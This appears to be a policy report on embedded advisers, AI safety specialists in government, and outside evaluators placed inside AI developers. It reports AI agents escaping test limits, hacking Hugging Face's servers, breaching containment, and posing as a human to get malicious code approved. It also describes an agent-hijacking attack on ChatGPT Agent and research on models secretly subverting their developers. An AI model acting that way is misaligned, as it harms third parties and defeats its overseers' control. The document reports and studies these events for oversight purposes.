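Science fellows are closer to embedded liaisons. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, usually for a year and often with a scientific society paying the salary. Fellows work in the host's office every day, but as general staff whose duties may have little to do with their own field. Crowley and Scott developed their programme partly because such fellowships take only a handful of scientists a year.

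Evaluations of these fellowships rely largely on what former fellows and their hosts report, and on the fellows' later careers. No published trial appears to have compared offices that received a fellow with offices that wanted one but did not get one. A fellow's effect on an office would be hard to infer from existing placements, because fellows and congressional offices interview and choose each other. For example, a fellow who cares about climate policy is likely to work for a member who already cares about it.

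A host's satisfaction is weak evidence that the fellow changed anything, because almost any office would welcome a capable extra staff member whom someone else pays. Counting meetings and briefings measures contact, but an office may ask for a briefing to support a decision it has already made. Better evidence would be a draft amendment from before the fellow's advice, the final version, and testimony from someone other than the fellow about why it changed. Many fellows later take permanent jobs in policy, which suggests that employers value them but not that their advice changed a decision.

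A fellow's placement within a legislature may matter as much as who the fellow is. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* draws on interviews with 24 legislators, staff and other experts in that state. The interviewees thought that lawmakers used non-partisan research mainly in policy committees and too little in the rest of the process, where political calculations often outweighed it. A fellow on a committee may therefore appear more influential than an equally good one elsewhere. Speed may be a fellow's main advantage over an outside researcher, because a fellow who already knows the literature can answer a question the same afternoon. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a review, notes that academic research often takes years, while the chance to change a policy may last weeks or months.

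Studies of embedded researchers, such as those Kneale and colleagues mapped, have similar weaknesses. Some are the researchers' own accounts, which can explain why a host organization excluded a researcher but can't show what it would have decided if the researcher had never been there.

*Knowledge exchange in the Pacific* (Mavoa, Waqa and colleagues, 2012) describes a plan to place brokers partly on site in six organisations in Fiji to help them develop policies against obesity. Each organisation would receive 15 to 18 months of workshops and individual support. The team planned to assess the project through interviews, a skills survey, the brokers' diaries and the documents that staff produced. More policy briefs would be a sign of progress, but a brief is only a proposal, and the plan had no comparison group. Dianne Russell and colleagues (2010) used brokers from fully inside the organisation,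 training Canadian physiotherapists to promote better assessment tools among their own colleagues. The colleagues reported using the tools more, and the gains lasted. This result is encouraging for embedding, but the study also lacked a comparison group and relied on self-reports.

### When the host already has the evidence

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with a specialist unit to improve letters, emails and other messages to residents. Although the evidence came from the cities' own residents rather than from elsewhere, the cities later adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases.

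Neither the strength of a trial's result nor the main features of the city strongly predicted whether the city adopted the message. The best predictor was whether the city had already been sending that kind of message. Cities adopted the new version 67% of the time when they had, and 12% of the time when the trial had required a new message. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. An improved sentence in an annual tax letter goes out again the next year unless someone removes it, but a new letter needs a budget, a mailing list and a person to send it.

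The cities did not randomly choose which trials would use existing messages, so other differences between the trials may explain part of the gap. But the gap is very large, which suggests that a liaison should spend quiet months changing the host's routines. A forecaster could persuade the operator to add a rule to the barrier's instructions that staff close it whenever the official flood probability passes 5%. The next warning would then trigger an existing procedure, and the operator would need a reason not to act. The rule would also stay in place after the liaison left.

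Even brief contact can overcome inertia and lead to a new policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) held a short session for a random selection of Brazilian mayors on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. The mayors' towns were later about 10 percentage points more likely to be using such letters than towns in the comparison group, an increase of roughly a third. But the letters were cheap and promised to bring in money, and using them didn't require anyone to admit a mistake.

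### How far the results apply to warnings

Most of these trials tested advice that a host could consider for months. A broker reached by email may be good enough for that but too slow for a warning, so the trials could underestimate what an on-site liaison would add.

These studies may also overestimate the effect of placed advisers. Congressional staff could ask for research on subjects they already cared about, whereas hosts often receive warnings they didn't ask for, and heeding those warnings often means stopping something they want to do. The Canadian and Australasian trials lasted about a year, which may be too short for capture to develop, and neither tested for it.

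The outcome measures in these trials are also poorly suited to warnings. The Canadian trial counted more programmes as better, and the hospital trial counted agreement with the recommendations as success. Those measures are reasonable when the research is sound and applies to everyone, but a similar measure for warnings would also reward a liaison for persuading the host to act on unsound ones.

The effect of advisers is harder to measure when the events they warn about are rare. Most managers in the hospital trial had a weekend roster to adjust, so each organisation could provide a result within the year. If a town faces a serious flood threat once in 20 years, a two-year trial in 100 towns would include only about ten such threats.

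### A trial of embedded liaisons

A better trial would start with decisions that come up often, such as closing a low road, opening a shelter or moving buses to higher ground. Local emergency offices would suit this trial because they make many of these decisions, and weather forecasts provide a probability for each. Each office would set its action thresholds before the trial.

All the offices would receive clear written warnings that name the decision to be made, because the Canadian emails suggest that good messages may be hard to improve on. One group would receive nothing more. A second would have a named forecaster to call at any hour, and a third would have an equally experienced forecaster working in the office, with the same telephone cover when that person is off duty. Comparing the second and third groups would show what having a forecaster in the office adds to round-the-clock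 telephone access.

A central team that doesn't know which offices have a forecaster would record the probability of harm for each decision. Researchers would score every action by its expected saving, which is the probability of harm times the loss the action would prevent, minus the cost of acting (*pL* − *C*). They would use this score whether or not the flood comes, so that a liaison gets no credit for making the host more nervous. They should analyze every office in its assigned group, even if it ignores its forecaster, because some real hosts will do that too.

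The trial would need to be large. Suppose each office faces 20 decisions over two years in which action is warranted, and offices with a remote forecaster act on half of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% with an embedded forecaster, each group would need about 166 decisions if the decisions were independent. But decisions by the same office tend to be alike. The usual correction is to multiply this number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions per office and *ρ* measures their similarity, from 0 to 1. Sarkies and colleagues found a value of 0.31 for wards under the same decision-makers. With that value, the multiplier is about 6.9, and each group needs roughly 1,150 decisions, or 58 offices. Running the trial for four years instead of two would only reduce the number of offices per group to 55.

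The trial would need 58 embedded forecasters, close to the 69 that Graham wanted for the whole country. It would need only about 38 if it included three remotely served offices, which are cheaper, for each embedded one. A gradual rollout to the 50 states, with half of them waiting two years, would be easier to arrange but could reliably detect a rise from 50% only if it reached about 72%.

Unannounced drills could supply the rare and unwelcome warnings. Officials would agree to take part without knowing the dates. The organisers might send simulated data indicating that a dam could fail on the day of the town's festival, then record what the liaison tells the host, whom the host calls and how long it takes to prepare an evacuation order. Repeating the drills each year would show whether liaisons become slower to pass on bad news. Drills are a better test of how people communicate a warning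 than of whether a mayor would have the courage to act on it, because the mayor loses nothing by cancelling an imaginary festival.

The same trial could test a much cheaper remedy, a rule requiring a named official to answer any warning above the action threshold in writing within an hour, giving the action taken or the reason for not acting. Half the offices in every group, chosen at random, would adopt the rule, so the researchers could estimate its average effect without recruiting more hosts. They would need a larger trial to find out whether the rule works better when the office also has a liaison.

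## AI safety specialists placed in governments

By late 2026, the United States, Britain and the European Union all had AI specialists working inside government. Some are fellows who spend a year or two in a congressional office or federal agency. Many more are employees of public bodies that test AI models. Few are embedded liaisons in the strict sense. The fellows are backed by outside organisations but mostly do general policy work, and the testers are in-house experts. The specialists also vary greatly in what they can do with a warning.

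### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

The non-profit TechCongress places technologists in the House and Senate. In *Where They're Serving*, it announces 15 fellows for 2026, its sixteenth cohort. They advise on AI, cybersecurity, privacy, export controls and energy, so a fellow who took the job because of AI may spend most of the week on other subjects. Fellows report to a senior member of their office's staff and do similar work to other staff, according to a job advertisement published in May (TechCongress, 2026).

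A fellow who learns of a danger can write a memo, draft a question for a hearing, or brief the member of Congress if the senior staffer agrees. But the member has little power to act quickly, because no single senator can stop a company from releasing a model and a bill usually takes months.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. It pays fellows $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year for one or two years, after ten weeks of part-time training. Its *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Senate Commerce Committee among past hosts. The 2025 cohort had 27 fellows, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Fellows in think tanks work outside government, and those in the Commerce Department are closer to quick decisions than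 those in Congress, because the department administers export controls and runs the government's model-testing centre.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs older science fellowships that cover every field. They matter here mainly because of who has funded some of the AI fellows.

### Staff who test the models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, in some cases before their release. In June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from leading AI companies. They can take a warning to the developer, to ministers or to the public. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an AISI job advertisement from that summer, claims "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. Recruiters may exaggerate, but Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was also the prime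 minister's AI adviser. Of the specialists discussed in this section, she came closest to being an embedded liaison, because she had the support of a technical organisation and a recognised role advising the decision-maker.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Its staff test models under voluntary agreements with developers and publish some of the results, but they cannot block a release.

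Specialists in the European Commission's AI Office have the strongest legal powers behind them. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and companies that do not comply risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 staff. The whole office has about 125, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act in the European Parliament, considers that far too few.

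| Specialist | Who pays | What they can do with a warning | Who must then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow in Congress | A fellowship programme, largely from private donations | Brief a member, draft a hearing question or part of a bill | The member, and usually Congress |
| Fellow in a US agency | A fellowship programme | Write advice inside the agency | The agency's leaders |
| AISI tester | The UK government | Test a model, tell the developer, advise ministers | The developer or ministers |
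| CAISI tester | The US government | Test a model, tell the developer, advise officials | The developer or the administration |
| AI Office specialist | The European Commission | Propose an information request, an evaluation or a fine | The Commission |
| Member of the EU scientific panel | Usually an outside employer, with EU pay for some tasks | Propose a qualified alert | The panel's majority, then the Commission |

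### The qualified alert

The mechanism in the last row of the table doesn't rely on placed staff. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, most of whom work at universities. They can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, under the procedure described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel needs reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the law's conditions for a model with "systemic risk". One such condition is high-impact capability, which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which must state the relevant facts and the reasons for concern.

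An alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and ask for protective measures. It can also lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk, which gives its developer further duties such as reporting serious incidents. The Commission decides whether to take any of these steps.

Panel members are better protected against capture than a placed specialist. They must not take instructions from anyone or have a conflict of interest with the developers, and they publish a declaration of interests. They also don't share an office with the officials who receive their warnings. But they have other jobs and may not know what the AI Office knows. A third of the members can ask the AI Office to demand information from a developer, but it may refuse.

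Majority voting can also block warnings about unlikely harms. Suppose the action threshold for a protective measure is 5%. If 25 of the 60 experts put the chance at 20% and the other 35 put it at 2%, the average is 9.5%, which is above the threshold. But a vote on whether the risk exceeds 5% would fail by 35 to 25. The 25 would have enough votes to request information, but not to issue an alert. The information might change some minds. The average is not always the better guide, because the 35 may know something the 25 do not. Even so, if the panel can send only its majority view, the Commission does not learn how worried the minority is.

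Alerts were also unavailable for ten of the twelve months in which the Commission had planned to rely on them. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would use alerts to monitor models until it gained its full powers in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel that issues them until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Now that the AI Office can demand information on its own initiative, an alert adds less than it would have then, although ignoring one would still be awkward for the Commission.

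### A flaw in ChatGPT Agent

In the clearest recent example of a government warning that led to action, the decision-maker was a company, OpenAI. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. CAISI's testers found two security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said that September that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

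OpenAI had an interest in appearing responsive, but the case is easy to believe. The testers could demonstrate the problem, the fix took little effort, and the people they warned had the authority to make it. Blackett's advice on the depth charges succeeded under similar conditions. OpenAI's fix didn't require anyone from CAISI to work inside the company or any other decision-maker's office. Testers would have a harder time persuading a company to delay a profitable product over a harm they couldn't demonstrate.

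### The British institute's own incident

On 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test. It had given AI agents internet access and a cybersecurity challenge, which it ran 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions. In the worst case, The Indian Express reported, an agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get someone to approve malicious code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published its findings a week later.

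Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, responded a day after publication. He defended the institute more than he addressed the danger it had found, telling the newspaper that the actions had failed, that the institute had stopped them quickly, and that it existed to find such behaviour.

Narayan responded more fully in a statement to Parliament on 7 September. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) describes the incident along with others at OpenAI and Anthropic. It lists £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan also mentioned new advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, a cybersecurity bill and several other measures. He did not attribute any of these to the institute's report alone. The £115 million came from a defence investment plan, and the bill covers all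 kinds of cyber threats.

The statement does show that the institute changed its own practice. It stopped the relevant tests and began to restrict internet access and monitor its agents in real time. Narayan also promised to consider, with evidence from the institute, whether cybersecurity rules should do more about autonomous AI. This could lead to a decision later.

Parliament also took up the subject. On 22 September, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) announced a hearing for 13 October. The possible questions it listed included whether companies would accept a duty to report serious safety incidents. On the day of the hearing, Collins (2026) reported in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* that the government was likely to include rules on reporting AI incidents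 in its cybersecurity bill.

If those rules become law, the institute may deserve some of the credit, but nobody can yet show how much. OpenAI had disclosed a larger incident before the institute published anything, and news coverage alone could have given ministers reason to want reporting rules. The documents link the institute's report to changes in its own tests, but not to a decision by ministers.

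It is also doubtful whether the report was a warning in the sense used here. It described what had happened, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that the institute advised readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". That advice was fair, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. Narayan added that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents. If he was right, the sensible response was for testers to follow that practice, and he had no urgent decision to make. An official who wanted ministers to do more would have needed to name the action and explain why it was urgent.

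### Questions from Brussels

The EU has the better record of expert advice being used in an official act. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of them covered model security, independent testing and monitoring after release. On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about those incidents.

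The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the panel contributed questions to these requests. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the breach had affected the EU and what the company had since changed. The account, from late November, does not mention a qualified alert, so the experts seem to have influenced the office through ordinary consultation rather than the formal procedure.

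The experts probably did not cause the information requests, because the office had already used its powers in August and the incidents had been in the news since July. They may have made the questions more precise, which would help because company lawyers often answer vague questions vaguely. But the requests protect people only if someone acts on the replies, and by late November the Commission had not announced any protective measure as a result.

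More than three months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the specific questions. Part of the difficulty was that officials did not know what had happened. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. Handling warnings better would not have helped where nobody had noticed an incident to warn about.

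The law's scope is also disputed. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that the current rules do not cover research and testing, which is when these incidents happened. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about this too. An AI Office specialist could therefore give a clear warning about a model in testing and convince all their colleagues, but still have to wait for a court to decide whether the office may act.

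### Who pays for the fellows

In October 2023, Politico published the first major criticism of how private donors fund AI fellowships. It reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was using Horizon to fund AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that this network steered lawmakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased algorithms. They also feared that the licensing rules some of its members favoured would protect leading AI companies from competition, and pointed out that Open Philanthropy had ties to some of those companies.

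Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda of its own and that its fellows held a range of views. It also says that donors play no part in choosing or placing fellows.

Both sides can be right, because donors can influence Congress without instructing fellows, by choosing which subjects get fellows. Open Philanthropy announced that all 15 people in the first class of an earlier scheme would work on AI or biosecurity policy. If nobody funds a similar group for housing, Congress will hear more about AI and biosecurity, even if every fellow gives honest and independent advice. Whether this influence is harmful depends on whether Congress was paying too little attention to those subjects beforehand.

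Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on American tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. The largest was $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Another $17.4 million, more than half the total, came through three charities that pass on money for other donors, so the filings do not identify who originally gave it. This makes donor influence harder to confirm or rule out.

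AI companies have also paid for fellows. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in Congress. A company that might face new regulation has a more obvious financial interest in the resulting policy than a foundation does. The model has also spread to other industries. In January 2026, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes bitcoin, began placing its own fellows in congressional offices. *BPI's Inaugural Cohort of Congressional Fellows* describes them as "embedded resources".

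None of this shows that a fellow changed a bill to suit a donor, but there is also no good evidence that fellows did not. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for prospective donors, relied on interviews with fellows and others in the policy world. It found that every fellow had obtained a placement and that all who had finished were still in policy or public service, but these findings do not show whether any fellow's advice served a donor.

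A senator may also discount a fellow's warning of an AI disaster if a donor worried about such disasters is known to pay the fellow's salary, just as EU governments discounted warnings about Georgia when they suspected national bias. The funding could therefore lead the senator to ignore a correct warning. Congress could avoid this problem by paying for the posts itself, or by having donors give to a common fund that it controlled, much as the regulator in Gujarat paid auditors from a central pool. Some donors would give less if they could not choose the subject, so Congress might have fewer specialists but trust them more.

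### Turnover and changes of government

Most fellows leave their host soon after learning how it works. By June 2025, TechCongress had placed 123 fellows, of whom 30 had become full-time congressional staff and the rest had moved on to other careers. More than 90% of Horizon's former fellows have taken full-time jobs in policy and government, but many of those jobs are with employers other than their host. Fellows who change employer this way keep their expertise in the field, but the office that hosted them has to start again.

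Permanent bodies are vulnerable in a different way, because a new government can change their priorities. The first director of the US AI Safety Institute left within weeks of Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission that put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. The technical work continued, and CAISI's testers found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent weeks after the renaming. Those were security flaws, which fitted the new priorities well. A warning about a harm outside those priorities might have been less well received.

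Britain's institute was reorganised more recently. On 22 July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which previously housed it. The agents escaped their test limits six days after the announcement. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake".

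The move may help with warnings, though. The institute now belongs to the department that serves the prime minister, and Narayan, who held a junior post under the previous prime minister, now attends Cabinet. He already knew the subject, so the institute did not have to teach it to a new minister in the middle of an incident. In September the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her new titles do not show whether she will see Burnham as often as she saw his predecessor. Like Warner's, her access could change even if her expertise does not.

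A foreign government can also disrupt this work by cutting off access to models. Collins reports that Trump asked for new American models to be withheld from British testers, although the institute has kept its access. The AI Office waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export-control orders, according to The New Indian Express, and an EU official said this could happen again. Because sharing is voluntary, Britain's testers also have to consider whether a harsh public report would make a developer less willing to share its next model. A British legal right to test would remove that worry, but it could not compel the American government to allow a model's export.

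## Outside evaluators placed inside AI developers

An embedded evaluator is a member of an outside organisation who works inside an AI developer to assess its models and safety practices, whereas government testers work from outside the companies whose models they study. For most warnings about a model, the developer is the decision-maker, because it chooses what to train, what to release and which safeguards to use. An embedded evaluator's warning therefore has a shorter route to the decision-maker than warnings had in the Beijing and Texas cases.

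These evaluators are only partly liaisons. They judge the host, as inspectors do, but have no legal right to be in the building. Most will also publish some of what they find, so other people may act on a warning if the host does not.

### From a suggestion to a promise

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a Californian non-profit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control. In an early online discussion of how outsiders might check AI companies' work, it raised the idea of having a METR employee sit inside a company and observe its processes. It suggested that this would take less of its labour than a full evaluation. It also thought the companies' reluctance to share information was a bigger obstacle than its own limited capacity.

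METR wrote *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to correct a belief that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would raise the alarm if something went wrong. In it, METR describes informal trials with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and says it did not yet have the formal arrangements it wanted.

The promises came after the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, investigated the incident. They had six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

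On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He pledged to let independent observers evaluate Anthropic's most powerful models from inside the company, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access".

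More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, responded on 18 September with a public letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what the evaluators find.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary and sets a lower standard. OpenAI says its own commitment is to "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An outside firm could assess a company's controls without anything like an employee's access, so OpenAI could keep to the accord and still break Altman's promise.

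### What Anthropic agreed to

The companies and the evaluators spent the next month negotiating. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. This problem is hard to resolve through negotiation because details of how a company trains a model may help its rivals and also be essential for judging the model's risks.

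METR set out its own conditions on 14 October, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees now had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they could publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

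Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. In the highest tier, they have similar publication rights and also get access like an employee's.

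SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will evaluate Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic described its partnerships other than the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited rights. Anthropic's promise not to veto findings therefore matters much more for METR than for the other partners so far.

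The evaluators also differ in who pays them. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. An investment that large gives Accenture good reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments, which would resemble the central fund that paid pollution auditors in Gujarat.

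In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's *Featured Research* also acknowledges that developers provide access and free use of their models. If METR offended Anthropic, it could lose the access its work depends on.

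Anthropic says it aims to narrow the gap between what it knows about its models and what its evaluators know, without publishing details that would help attackers or competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company withholds its models' architecture (their internal design) because the evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. The METR team is walled off even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

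The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic admits that its comparison with bank examiners is imperfect, since examiners have legal authority.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reproduces many of the terms.

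Apollo Research will test four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers. The claims are that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These are good subjects for an outside check because each could be false.

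METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can choose what to investigate within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on its scope.

Transluce has about six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment, of about eight weeks, is planned for early 2027.

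Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will help OpenAI monitor and correct training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. Goodfire is the closest of the four to an embedded liaison because its main job is to bring expertise to OpenAI, which also makes it the least useful as an independent check.

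Apollo's terms are the most detailed of the four, which makes them the best comparison with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about models subverting control |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
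| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only after telling OpenAI |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
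| Publication | No veto | Two reports, with limits on what employees have said |

The limits on publishing what employees have said could matter most. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but without independent evidence it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

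Such a rule makes some sense because engineers can be mistaken and a false report could do real damage. But the rule gives OpenAI control over any fact that leaves no record. Apollo's right to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something would at least make frequent refusals visible.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics think these terms fall well short of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluation team. Mowshowitz points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its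 own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for judging the company's safety claims.

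The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept its promise. An employee can ordinarily message a colleague without asking permission, which is different from having a few weeks with selected records. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still keep the promise later, and several critics, including Mowshowitz, welcomed the work despite its limits.

Narrow access may be enough to test a narrow claim. For example, Apollo needs training records far more than Slack access to find out whether training rewarded a model for deceiving its developers. But narrow access is much worse for discovering problems that nobody has thought to ask about. Finding such problems was the best argument for placing a forecaster in Joplin. Von Arx similarly argues that employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

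Suppose that 200 employees work on safety-relevant systems, five of them know about a fault, and OpenAI has approved 20 for interviews. If it chose them at random, there would be about a 41% chance that the list included at least one of the five. The chance would be lower if managers chose people who shared their view of the risks, even if they weren't trying to hide anything. If evaluators were allowed to talk to all 200, any of the five could approach them about the fault, although there would be no guarantee that they met.

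### The three dismissals

Around the start of October, after Altman's promise but before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him over the way he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

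Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers said in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators.

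OpenAI gave a different account in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said that an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. OpenAI did not say what the breach was. The company also denied ever having dismissed anyone for raising concerns and repeated its commitment to outside evaluators. The Wall Street Journal's first report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* on thezvi, cited unnamed people who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

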